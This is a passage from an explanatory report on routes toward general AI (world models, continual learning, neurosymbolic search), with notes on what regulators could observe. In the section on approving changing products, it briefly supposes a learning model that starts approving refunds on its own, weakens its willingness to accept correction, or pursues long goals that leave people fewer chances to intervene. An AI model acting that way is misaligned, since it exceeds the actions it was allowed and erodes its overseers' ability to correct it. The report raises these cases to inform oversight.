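| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

These results are impressive given the small amount of robot data, but they are noisy. A success rate of 80% in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%, and V-JEPA 2 did better at moving a cup than at the simpler task of grasping one. The moving task included extra photographs of the intermediate steps, which may have helped.

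V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to plan one movement and Cosmos took 4 minutes, although V-JEPA 2 evaluated ten times as many possibilities. It was therefore about 150 times faster per possibility. This is the best evidence for LeCun's claim that predicting pixels is wasteful. However, Cosmos was also a much larger model, and Assran and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it.

The model has serious limits as a route to a general-purpose machine. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. People had to supply the intermediate photographs because the model could not plan the whole task by itself. As it predicts further ahead, its errors grow and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. In a test on kitchen videos, its five best guesses at a person's next action, made one second in advance, included the right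 answer about 40% of the time. This was well above the previous record of 28%, but the model did worse at longer intervals.

### Genie and other generated worlds

Google DeepMind's Genie models predict the picture itself. A user describes a scene and then moves through it, and the model generates each new frame from the earlier frames and the user's latest command. Genie 3, from August 2025, generates 24 frames a second. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) explain in *Genie 3* that working frame by frame is harder than generating a whole video at once, because inaccuracies accumulate. Even so, the model could use details from up to a minute earlier.

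DeepMind calls world models a stepping stone to AGI mainly because they could simulate any number of different environments for agents to train in. V-JEPA 2, by contrast, uses its predictions to choose a real robot arm's next action.

Genie 4 came out in October 2026 with sound and more realistic movement, and language models now guide it. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash processes the incoming frames, plans the next steps and checks whether they happened. In a robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan and Genie 4 renders a robot carrying it out.

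The simulations are still short. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* gives a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction, while 凤凰网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026) cites a report of up to two minutes. DeepMind had already claimed a few minutes for Genie 3, so most of the progress has been in realism and control. Objects can also change while out of view, and sometimes while in view. Popular AI collected viewers' observations of Google's demonstrations, including a castle tower that turns from square to round and a helmet that appears on a motorcyclist. A video game stores the fact that a door is locked, but Genie may have to generate the door again. An agent trained in such a world could learn bad habits, and Google has not published a test of Genie 4's physics against real measurements.

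However, generated worlds are getting better with scale. World Labs, which the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li co-founded in 2024, released a model in September that produces video and three-dimensional scenes. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) reports that the model's performance improves with more training compute, and the company expects this to continue. The claim that generative methods work badly for sensor data looks weaker than it did a few years ago, at least for making convincing pictures.

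### AMI Labs and robots in 2026

AMI's results so far are research papers about small systems. French Tech Journal wrote that JEPAs had been "notoriously fragile" to train, and in March LeCun's team published LeWorldModel, a design intended to fix this. Tech Times reported that preprints from his circle in late May supported the theory behind JEPA but found current models brittle. According to French Tech Journal (2026), five AMI researchers in October described a stack of JEPAs in which each level predicts further ahead than the one below. For example, a high level could plan to empty the dishwasher while a low level works out how to grip a plate. This addresses V-JEPA 2's trouble with long tasks.

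In another October result, a robot planner reached 70% success on a Franka arm, the type Meta had used. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that the researchers used their own benchmark and tested the planner against general robot models, so the figure can't be compared with V-JEPA 2's 80% on cups. A JEPA with 109 million parameters also beat the much larger language model Qwen2.5-72B, but on a custom measure of how well its representations matched those of vision models. Neither system is a general agent that competes with the leading language models.

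The main alternative in robotics is the *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Developers often build these models on language models and train them on human demonstrations. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed its π0.5 model tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside its training data, though not reliably. The best argument for AMI's approach is still that V-JEPA 2 needed little robot data. Nobody has yet shown that this advantage holds for tasks as varied as housework.

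### Must a capable agent have a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent reliably achieves a wide range of goals with many steps, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the probabilities that govern its environment. Some researchers have hoped to avoid world models by training agents to react well to whatever they see, but the proof implies that a sufficiently general agent would learn one anyway.

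The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot succeeds in 70% of its attempts to pick up a wet cup, and we want to find this out without watching any attempts. We give the robot a goal it can meet in two ways: press the left button and then succeed at most *k* times in 100 tries, or press the right button and then succeed more than *k* times. A competent robot presses the right button if *k* is 40 and the left if *k* is 90. By repeating the question with other values of *k*, we find that the robot's choice switches near 70, which reveals the probability.

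An imperfect agent gives a less precise answer. If *P* is the true probability of some result and *P̂* is the reconstructed one, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where *n* is the number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle and *δ* is its maximum failure rate compared with the best possible agent. With *P* = 0.7 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 for 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 and 0.02 for 1,001. An agent that handles longer tasks must therefore have a more accurate model. There is an exception for agents that pursue only immediate results, which need no world model at all.

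The theorem also leaves a gap for rare events. If an accident has a probability of 0.001, the error at 101 steps can be almost five times that probability, so an agent could pass every test in the theorem while encoding almost no information about the accident.

The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which the agent can see everything and can get from any state to any other. A kitchen where a glass can break doesn't meet the last condition, because the break can't be undone. The theorem also assumes that the agent always acts the same way in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything, but still requires a finite world with no irreversible steps. In a simulated world with 20 states, Richens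 and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

Both sides of the dispute over language models can use this result. A defender can say that a model able to finish a week's programming must already have some sort of world model, whether or not anyone designed one. A critic can reply that general ability requires an accurate world model, and that a model may never get one from text. Richens and colleagues think their result strengthens the case for building world models explicitly, as LeCun proposes. Language models can also serve as explicit world models. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), a language model reads the state of a game and a possible move and describes the likely result in words, which the agent then uses to plan.

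The theorem can't settle this because it applies to one environment at a time. Success at programming is evidence that an agent has a good model of software, but little evidence that it has a good model of physical objects such as wet cups. The theorem also holds whether or not the agent uses its model for planning.

### LeCun's predictions against the results

LeCun has made several testable claims. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this. OpenAI's chatbots answered such questions correctly within about a year.

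In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun argued that compounding errors doom any system that writes one token at a time. Even at one error per 10,000 tokens, a chain of thought of 30,000 tokens would stay correct only 5% of the time. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake, and reasoning models often do. JEPA planners also accumulate errors, and they correct for them by taking a new picture after each movement.

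*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a set of course slides by Wollowski (2024), quotes LeCun's view that language models' thinking and planning were "very limited". That view was reasonable in 2024, but it is hard to reconcile with the research-level proofs and week-long software tasks of 2026. In his April 2026 slides, LeCun also asks why AI can't solve new problems the first time it sees them. Five months later, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3.

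His examples from the physical world have held up better. No robot on sale can reliably clear the table in just any home. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but their developers needed enormous amounts of driving and simulation, far more than the 20 hours a human learner needs. His broader claim about text is now harder to test because the leading models also train on images and other data.

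LeCun's mistakes have mostly been about what language models could learn to do with symbols. He has so far been right that machines learn physical skills slowly. Whether this slow progress prevents AGI depends on the definition. DeepMind's levels of AGI leave out physical tasks, so a system could qualify without physical skills.

### What a regulator could see

A compute threshold could miss this route. Figures from Assran and colleagues imply that training V-JEPA 2 took about seven years on a single A100 chip, or less than 10^23 FLOP, which is under a hundredth of the 10^25 threshold in European law. Larger generated worlds may need much more. The companies building world models are also different from the ones regulators know best, and they disclose little. AMI describes itself as in a "research and building phase", and even a supplier of training data knows little about how its customers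 will use it, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Large purchases of robot recordings or factory video would be an early sign of this work, and some of that material contains personal data, which gives privacy authorities a reason to ask questions. The research arm of CNIL, France's privacy authority, has already published an analysis, *From language models to world models*. Robots are easy to see, and laws on machinery, vehicles and medical devices already hold manufacturers responsible for their safety, but those laws apply late and to one product at a time. They would not cover a world model that a company uses only to train software agents, and a safety test of one robot may reveal little about what the same model will do in another.

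## Systems that keep learning after release

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so what happens in one session does not change how it handles the next. A system capable of *continual learning* would gain lasting knowledge and skill after release without losing what it already had. Some researchers and commentators think this ability is the main thing today's models lack.

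### The case that lasting learning is missing

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) came to this view after spending more than a hundred hours building AI tools for his show. He asked models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked, but the models did not improve with practice.

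Patel compares prompting to teaching the saxophone from written notes. A student tries once, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. Patel found that models did improve within a session after he had rewritten a few of their paragraphs, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. Automatic summaries did not preserve enough of it either. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, often undid an optimisation it had worked out with him because the summary left out the reason for it.

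Patel therefore expected less than a quarter of white-collar jobs to disappear if AI progress stopped in mid-2025. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work. In December 2025, he said that labs would probably release something called continual learning in 2026, but that human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

David Silver led the work on DeepMind's Go programs, and Richard Sutton wrote "The Bitter Lesson". In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people cannot take a system far beyond what people know, and that the best human data is running out. Their example of what comes next is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. They want agents to learn from streams of experience that last for years,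 with rewards based on measured results. A health assistant, for example, could follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and earn reward when the person's resting heart rate improves.

This would supply scores for some of the tasks that reinforcement learning now handles badly. But success in mathematics is weak evidence that the health assistant would learn much, because a proof checker returns a clear result quickly, while a heart rate changes slowly and for many reasons. Silver and Sutton also count adaptation within a model's working text as learning, so in their view an agent has to carry experience forward, but its weights need not change.

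### Why networks forget

The obvious solution is to keep training the model on its work, but new training can destroy old skills. Suppose a network estimates café bills using two weights, one for the price of a coffee and one for the price of a cake. Both start at zero. It first trains on a bill of $1 for one coffee, which raises the coffee weight to 1. It then trains on a bill of $3 for a coffee and a cake. The network predicts $1, so training adds the missing $2 by raising each weight by 1, to 2 for coffee and 1 for cake. The network now gets the second bill right but prices a single coffee at $2. Weights of 1 and 2 would have fitted both bills, but they fit the second bill no better than 2 and 1 do.

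Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. Developers can avoid it by mixing old examples with the new ones, but then they have to keep the old data and train on it again, and the amount grows with every task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a method called *elastic weight consolidation*, which protects the weights that matter most to the old task. While the network learns task B, training minimises

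L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

*L_B* is the error on the new task, *θᵢ* is the current value of weight *i*, and *θ*_A,ᵢ* is its value after task A. *Fᵢ* estimates how much changing that weight would damage performance on task A, and *λ* sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value like a spring, which is stiffer for weights that matter more to task A.

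In the café example, the cake weight had no effect on the first bill, so its *F* is zero and it can move freely. The spring holds the coffee weight at 1 while the cake weight rises to 2, and both bills are correct. If the springs were equally stiff, the coffee weight might stop at 1.5 and the cake weight at 0.5, which would make both bills wrong.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation on images of handwritten digits, using a different fixed shuffle of the pixels for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved the first task fairly well but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned many tasks in sequence with only a modest rise in errors. They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, scoring each game from 0 to 1, where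 1 meant human level or better. With ordinary training, the total score for all ten games stayed below 1, while agents trained with elastic weight consolidation learned to play several.

Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, repeated the digit experiments and confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting but slightly slows learning on new tasks. Digits and Atari games are very different from office work, though. The games came in separate blocks, and the agent had an extra component for recognising which one it was playing. An employee's tasks are mixed together, and many of them require the same skills.

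### Nested Learning, self-written lessons and stored notes

Google's researchers compare today's models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the speeds at which parts of a network change. In a transformer, the attention mechanism responds to every new token, while the weights that store most of the model's knowledge stay fixed after training. Their design, Hope, adds blocks of weights that update at speeds in between. In simplified form, a block with an interval of *C* tokens changes by

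θ_new = θ_old − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_C)

where each *g* is the correction suggested by one token and *η* sets the size of the step. One block might update every 500 tokens and another every 50,000. If new material overwrites something in the fast block, the slow block may still hold it, and the design lets the fast block partly recover it.

In the most relevant experiment, models had to learn to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in their input. An ordinary model managed when given only one language, but when given one after the other, its scores fell almost to the level it reached from pretraining alone. A version with three extra levels of memory, also given both languages in sequence, nearly matched the ordinary model's single-language scores. This is good evidence that the extra levels reduce forgetting over two tasks, but weak evidence that they would do so over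 six months in a job.

Hope also has weaknesses. When the researchers trained models from scratch and hid several facts in a text of 16,000 tokens, a transformer retrieved the right one 61% of the time and Hope only 15%. A variant of Hope that kept the transformer's attention mechanism also scored 61%. The largest models they trained from scratch had 1.3 billion parameters, so the paper doesn't show whether the benefit would hold for frontier models. According to Google's announcement, *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), the approach is meant to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. The paper states more cautiously that forgetting is not solved in general, because a network with limited capacity has to discard something to make room for new information.

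Another method lets the model write its own training data. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT published SEAL, in which a model reads a passage and writes notes on its implications. A program trains a copy of the model on those notes, then tests the copy on the passage without showing it the text. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kinds of notes that improve test results. Accuracy reached 47%, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage itself. But as the model trained on successive passages, it did worse on earlier ones.

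The approach that needs the least computing leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores memory outside the model. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) applies Google's idea of updating at several speeds to saved prompts and answers. One store holds recent exchanges, and a longer-lasting one keeps those that recur or seem important. In a test, the system found a usable stored answer for about 148 of 310 prompts (47.7%). Reusing answers saves computing, but it is much easier than getting better at a job.

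### Whether notes and frequent retraining are enough

Patel's critics think ordinary methods can do most of what he wants. Daniel Miessler, in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, calls the problem a "skill issue" and thinks a hundred hours of tinkering was too little to learn what the tools can do. Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that once the technology is ready, a person has to work out how to make AI do a task only once. This is a fair point about software, since people can copy working instructions as often as they like. It applies less to Patel's editors, whose skill is hard to write down.

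In a comment on Patel's essay, Ryan Greenblatt argued that the gap is one of degree. People mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly how reinforcement learning works. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but both are improving. He thought simple retraining with a little reinforcement learning would probably work for the podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet turned it into an easy-to-use product. He also expected AI to automate AI research before it could learn as well as the best human learners.

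An *AI 2027* co-author described in another comment how retraining might gradually become continual learning. A company would train its model on new workplace data weekly, then daily, until researchers found a more elegant method. He gave a 50% chance of flexible learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because he expected AI to speed up the research. Forgetting is a smaller obstacle on this path, since a company with a data centre can store old examples and mix them in. Confidentiality may be a larger one, because Patel expects enormous gains from one model combining what its copies learn in every job, but a law firm won't want what its copy learns to reach a rival.

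Patel also thinks the labs' spending is evidence that AGI is not imminent. The labs pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a spreadsheet. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. But teaching a common skill once, before release, could be cheaper than having millions of copies learn it separately.

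Results from 2026 support both sides. Models with fixed weights now finish week-long software tasks, so a lot of valuable work evidently does not require lasting learning. But Claude Fable 5.1's cluttered chart in Epoch AI's test suggests that examples in the input are not always enough to teach a model a house style. METR's tasks cannot settle the question because they do not test whether a model improves at the same job over months.

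A better test would use one model in several real offices for six months without upgrading it to a newer release. Some copies would keep notes and long records of their work, others would also have their weights retrained on that work, and newly hired people would do the same job. If the copies with notes improved about as fast as the people, Patel would be wrong that a new kind of learning is needed. If they levelled off after a few weeks while the people kept improving, he would be right that notes are not enough, and the retrained copies would show whether existing training methods could close the gap. Testers would also have to recheck old skills, because a system could lose earlier skills as it improved at new work.

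### Approving a product that will change

Continual learning creates a problem for any law that relies on a test before release, because the tested system will have changed within a few months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, already faces a small version of this problem. A significant change to a device normally needs a new application, but since December 2022 the law has let a maker file a *predetermined change control plan* with its original application and then make the listed changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives guidance on such plans for AI, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the version issued in August 2025.

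In the plan's three parts, the maker lists the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them and what results they must achieve, and assesses their benefits and risks. The guidance covers both automatic updates and updates that people carry out. Under the guidance, the maker should also explain what will trigger retraining, how users will learn of a change, and whether it can return devices to an earlier version.

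One of the FDA's examples is software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. Its maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms without missing many more real emergencies. Suppose the original catches 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of two percentage points. If the retrained version catches 89% and clearly gives fewer false alarms, the maker can release it without a new application, provided the maker carried out the agreed tests. In the FDA's other scenario, the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new application before offering this feature, because the plan did not include the feature or a way to test it.

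Each software update in this example must be compared with the original device, which prevents a gradual decline in the detection rate. If each update could lose two percentage points against the previous one, five updates could take the rate from 90% to 80% without breaking the rule. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can try to seize the product or get a court order against it.

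Much of this would carry over to a general model. A developer could file its retraining methods, a fixed set of tests, the results that would stop an update and a way to undo one. Listing the intended changes would be harder, because a patient monitor has one purpose, whereas people want a general model to learn things its developer did not foresee. The plan could instead name traits that must not change, such as the model's ability to help with a cyberattack or its willingness to accept correction, and require a new review if one did. This would work only for dangers that somebody had thought to test for, and in the example the monitor's maker noticed the new ability only by chance.

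A general model might also learn separately for each customer, leaving thousands of versions to test. The FDA already asks whether an update will go to every device or only to one hospital. A plan for general models would need spot checks, since nobody could fully test every copy. It would also have to cover stored notes, because they can change what a system does without changing its weights.

Forbidding all changes after approval would block repairs, although it would be simpler. Silver and Sutton note that a learning agent could notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and adjust. They also acknowledge that agents pursuing goals over long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene. That is a good reason to check these agents on a schedule.

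### What a regulator could see

When a system keeps learning after release, a regulator has to watch how it changes in use, because new abilities may not coincide with a release date. Useful records include update logs, repeated results on the same tests, incident reports linked to particular versions, and changes in the work customers give the system. A customer service model that starts approving refunds by itself should be reviewed again even if its name and version number are unchanged. Most of these signs appear only after people have begun to rely on the system, though a change plan filed in advance would show earlier what the developer intends. Any duty tied to release, such as a single test beforehand, would miss what the system learns afterwards. Compute thresholds could miss it too. Retraining a model with 300 billion parameters on a billion tokens every day would take about 6.6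 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, less than a tenth of the 10^25 FLOP threshold in European law. Regulators would see least when people download a model's weights and continue training it on their own machines.

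## Neural networks combined with symbolic search

Some researchers think AI's real weakness is its dependence on neural networks alone, which better memory would not change. In *symbolic* AI, which dominated the field until the 1980s, a program searches explicit facts and rules, such as "if x is a parent of y, then x is older than y", for a chain that leads to an answer. A *hybrid*, or neurosymbolic, system combines a neural network with explicit rules, programs or search. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for hybrids for more than two decades. François Chollet, a former Google engineer who designed a well-known series of tests for general intelligence, holds a similar view.

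### The case for explicit rules

Marcus often cites an experiment in which he trained a small network to output whatever binary number it received, using only even numbers, which end in 0. The network copied new even numbers correctly but turned 1111 into 1110. It had learned that the last digit is always 0, which fitted every example. A one-line program, f(x) = x, copies any number, because x stands for any input. Marcus concluded that a mind needs rules with variables like x, and that networks do not reliably learn such rules from examples. Today's models copy odd numbers easily, but he thinks the same weakness explains their mistakes in situations unlike their training data.

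Symbolic systems have a different problem. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 20 possible steps at each point, there are about 10 trillion ten-step sequences. If a network can narrow the choice to two plausible steps each time, only 1,024 sequences remain. Chollet therefore wants to use a network's intuition to guide the search for an exact answer. ARC Prize, the foundation he started with Mike Knoop in 2024, published a post that October on beating his tests by combining deep learning with program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs.

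### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies this idea to mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step is logically valid. Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. The proof starts with a = 2m and b = 2n, and the goal is to find a whole number k such that a + b = 2k. If the network proposes k = m + n, the goal becomes 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), and ordinary algebra finishes the proof. If it proposes k = m − n, the remaining equation is generally false, so the attempt fails.

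Hard proofs need many steps, so AlphaProof searches a tree of possibilities with a method adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. In simplified form, it next tries the step *s* with the highest value of

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √N / (1 + n(s))

*P(s)* is the probability the network gives to step *s*, and *Q(s)* measures how promising the step has looked so far. *N* is the number of tries made from this point, *n(s)* is how many of them used step *s*, and *c* sets how much the search explores. Suppose *c* is 1 and the program has made 16 tries, 15 of them with a step that has a *P* of 0.8 and a *Q* of 0.1. That step now scores 0.3. An untried step with a *P* of 0.1 and a *Q* of 0 scores 0.4, so the program tries the untried step next.

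Mathematicians had written too few Lean proofs to train a system like AlphaProof. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, had a version of Gemini translate about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem. Mistranslations did little harm, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the mistranslated statements. Each proof that Lean accepted became training data, which made the network better at proposing steps and allowed it to prove harder statements. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants and trained on them before returning to the original.

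At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and He, 2024) describes the original AlphaGeometry, which pairs a network trained on synthetic theorems with a deduction program. The network suggests extra points and lines, and the program deduces their consequences. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the two systems' combined score, 28 out of 42, as equal to a silver medal, one point short of gold. However, people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

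A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They worked in ordinary English within the contestants' time limits and did not use Lean. The problems were different and the labs had another year to improve, so the two results are not a clean comparison of methods. But the later result shows that a system can write olympiad-level proofs without using a symbolic checker as it works. Expert graders had to read every proof, whereas Lean could check AlphaProof's automatically, an advantage that matters more for a 300-page proof than for an olympiad answer.

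### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for programs instead of proofs. A person supplies a working program and an evaluator, a second program that scores versions of the first. AlphaEvolve prompts Gemini with some of the best versions so far to produce a changed version, then runs and scores the result. Good versions join the pool of examples for later rounds. The process resembles breeding, but the language model's changes often make sense, unlike random mutations, which usually break a program.

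AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 grids of numbers. The schoolbook method needs 64 separate multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Gemini can suggest wild ideas because the evaluator discards the ones that fail. The search depends on that evaluator, so AlphaEvolve cannot help with a problem until somebody can write one for it. Nobody knows how to write an evaluator for good management, for example.

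### Chollet's definition and his tests

In 2019 Chollet proposed that intelligence is not skill but efficiency in acquiring it. His full definition is long, but roughly

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × novelty of the task) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

If two people reach the same level at an unfamiliar card game, one after three hands and the other after 3,000, the faster learner is more intelligent by this measure. A highly skilled chess program may score very low because it needed an enormous amount of practice.

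He designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this. In the first version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas about objects, shapes and counting. Version 2 keeps the format, but its puzzles often combine several rules. Version 3 consists of simple video games without instructions, which players control with a few keys and clicks. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that the player has to discover both how the game works and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs on each level, compared with the median for people who finished it.

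| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Typical human time | 30 seconds per puzzle | 5 minutes per puzzle | a few minutes per game |
| Average person | 64% | about 60% | not comparable |
| Winner of the first contest | about 20% (2020) | 24% (2025) | 73% (2026) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% or 70.3% |

ARC Prize often says that humans score 100%. This means that people collectively solved every task, not that any one person solved them all.

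AI models have solved each version of the ARC-AGI benchmark faster than the one before. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on version 1 in December 2024, at a cost of $2,680 for 100 puzzles. In May 2026 the leading models still scored below 1% on version 3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, but one of them had nearly solved it by September.

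The two figures for GPT-6.2 Astra on version 3 come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and reflect different software around the same model. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The second setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with 81.2%. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, the second setup raised the score from 62.7% to 99.9% and cut the cost from about $26,000 to $19,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That is still expensive, since $19,000 would have paid human testers to finish roughly a thousand games, at $115 for a session of about nine games plus $5 for each game completed.

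In the richer setup, the model also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. By the test's measure, it learned more efficiently than people, which is what Chollet had asked for. But the score counts only moves made in the game, while his 2019 formula counts all experience, which for a language model includes trillions of tokens of text and possibly extensive practice on similar puzzles. The foundation suspects that models had such practice on the older versions. In one of its tests, Gemini 3 correctly named the colours that ARC's numbers stand for without being told. ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that the model is AGI. A fourth version, planned for early 2027, will test whether AI can invent new ideas.

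### Vindicated or absorbed?

Marcus argued in 2025 that the industry had quietly adopted his view, since its best models did better when they could run code. Results from 2026 strengthen his case. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had existing models write the rules of each game as a program, test it against everything seen so far, and use it to plan their moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on the public games by itself and 95% with this method. The result is self-reported, and the team reran weak games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score, but these caveats probably don't account for such a large gain.

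Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, removed the neural network. Their symbolic program solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. When they combined it with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest with 24%, the score rose to 31.5%. This is good evidence that the two methods solve partly different puzzles.

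The rival reading is that neural networks have learned to use symbolic methods as a tool, much as a person learns to use a calculator. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that better memory alone tripled GPT-5.6's score. Less than two months after Zeng and colleagues published their method, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on games outside the public set without running any code. It used symbolic methods that nobody had built into it. It made up an algebraic shorthand to track objects and plan moves, and when ARC Prize separately let it run code, it wrote a maze solver and a program to predict guards' movements.

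Hybrids have not been consistently more robust than other methods. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of 82 approaches, found that symbolic, neural and hybrid methods all scored two to three times lower on version 2 of the ARC-AGI benchmark than on version 1. Low cost is not unique to hybrids either. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on a single gaming graphics card, with no symbolic search.

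This dispute is partly about words, because a language model that runs Python is a hybrid if one counts the whole system and a neural network if one counts only the weights. But the two sides also make different predictions. If learning absorbs symbolic methods, the advantage of hand-designed structure should shrink with each new model. If Marcus is right, that advantage should persist, and the performance of models without code or checkers should level off. On ARC-AGI-3 the advantage nearly vanished within one generation, and the 2025 olympiad results also point toward the first prediction.

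They also disagree about work that has no formal language, such as negotiating or running a team. A hybrid supporter would expect progress there to wait until someone turns the work into rules or programs. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team says AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once they are formalised, and cites the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The models' weaker results on office tasks fit this expectation, but they also fit the simpler explanation that developers lack a good way to score such work in training. If a model became excellent at negotiation through practice alone, that would be strong evidence against the hybrid view.

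So far the evidence favours absorption as the explanation for how the models improved. Marcus's case is stronger on reliability, because even rare errors add up over a long proof and an independent checker can find them wherever they occur. That is a reason to keep symbolic checkers even if models no longer need them to reason well.

### What a regulator could see

A capable hybrid might need very little training of its own. Vakde's run took an hour and a half and used roughly 10^18 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the 10^25 threshold in European law. His network can do only grid puzzles, however, and the more capable low-compute systems start from a large model that someone else has trained. The system in Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 in twelve hours on four modest chips, using an open Chinese model with 176 billion parameters. A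 regulator could see the release of such a model, but probably not what people later build around it. A compute threshold or a test of the bare model would miss those additions, which can matter a great deal. The software around GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score from 13% to 95%. Testers therefore need to try a model with the best available tools. Hybrids make some inspections easier, because an inspector can run a proof through Lean again or read the program that an agent used to plan. But Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, and GPT-6 Astra's best score depended on hidden reasoning that even ARC Prize could not read. A rule could require developers to keep the programs, plans and checker results of systems in high-risk uses, so that inspectors could examine them after an accident.

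## Copying the brain

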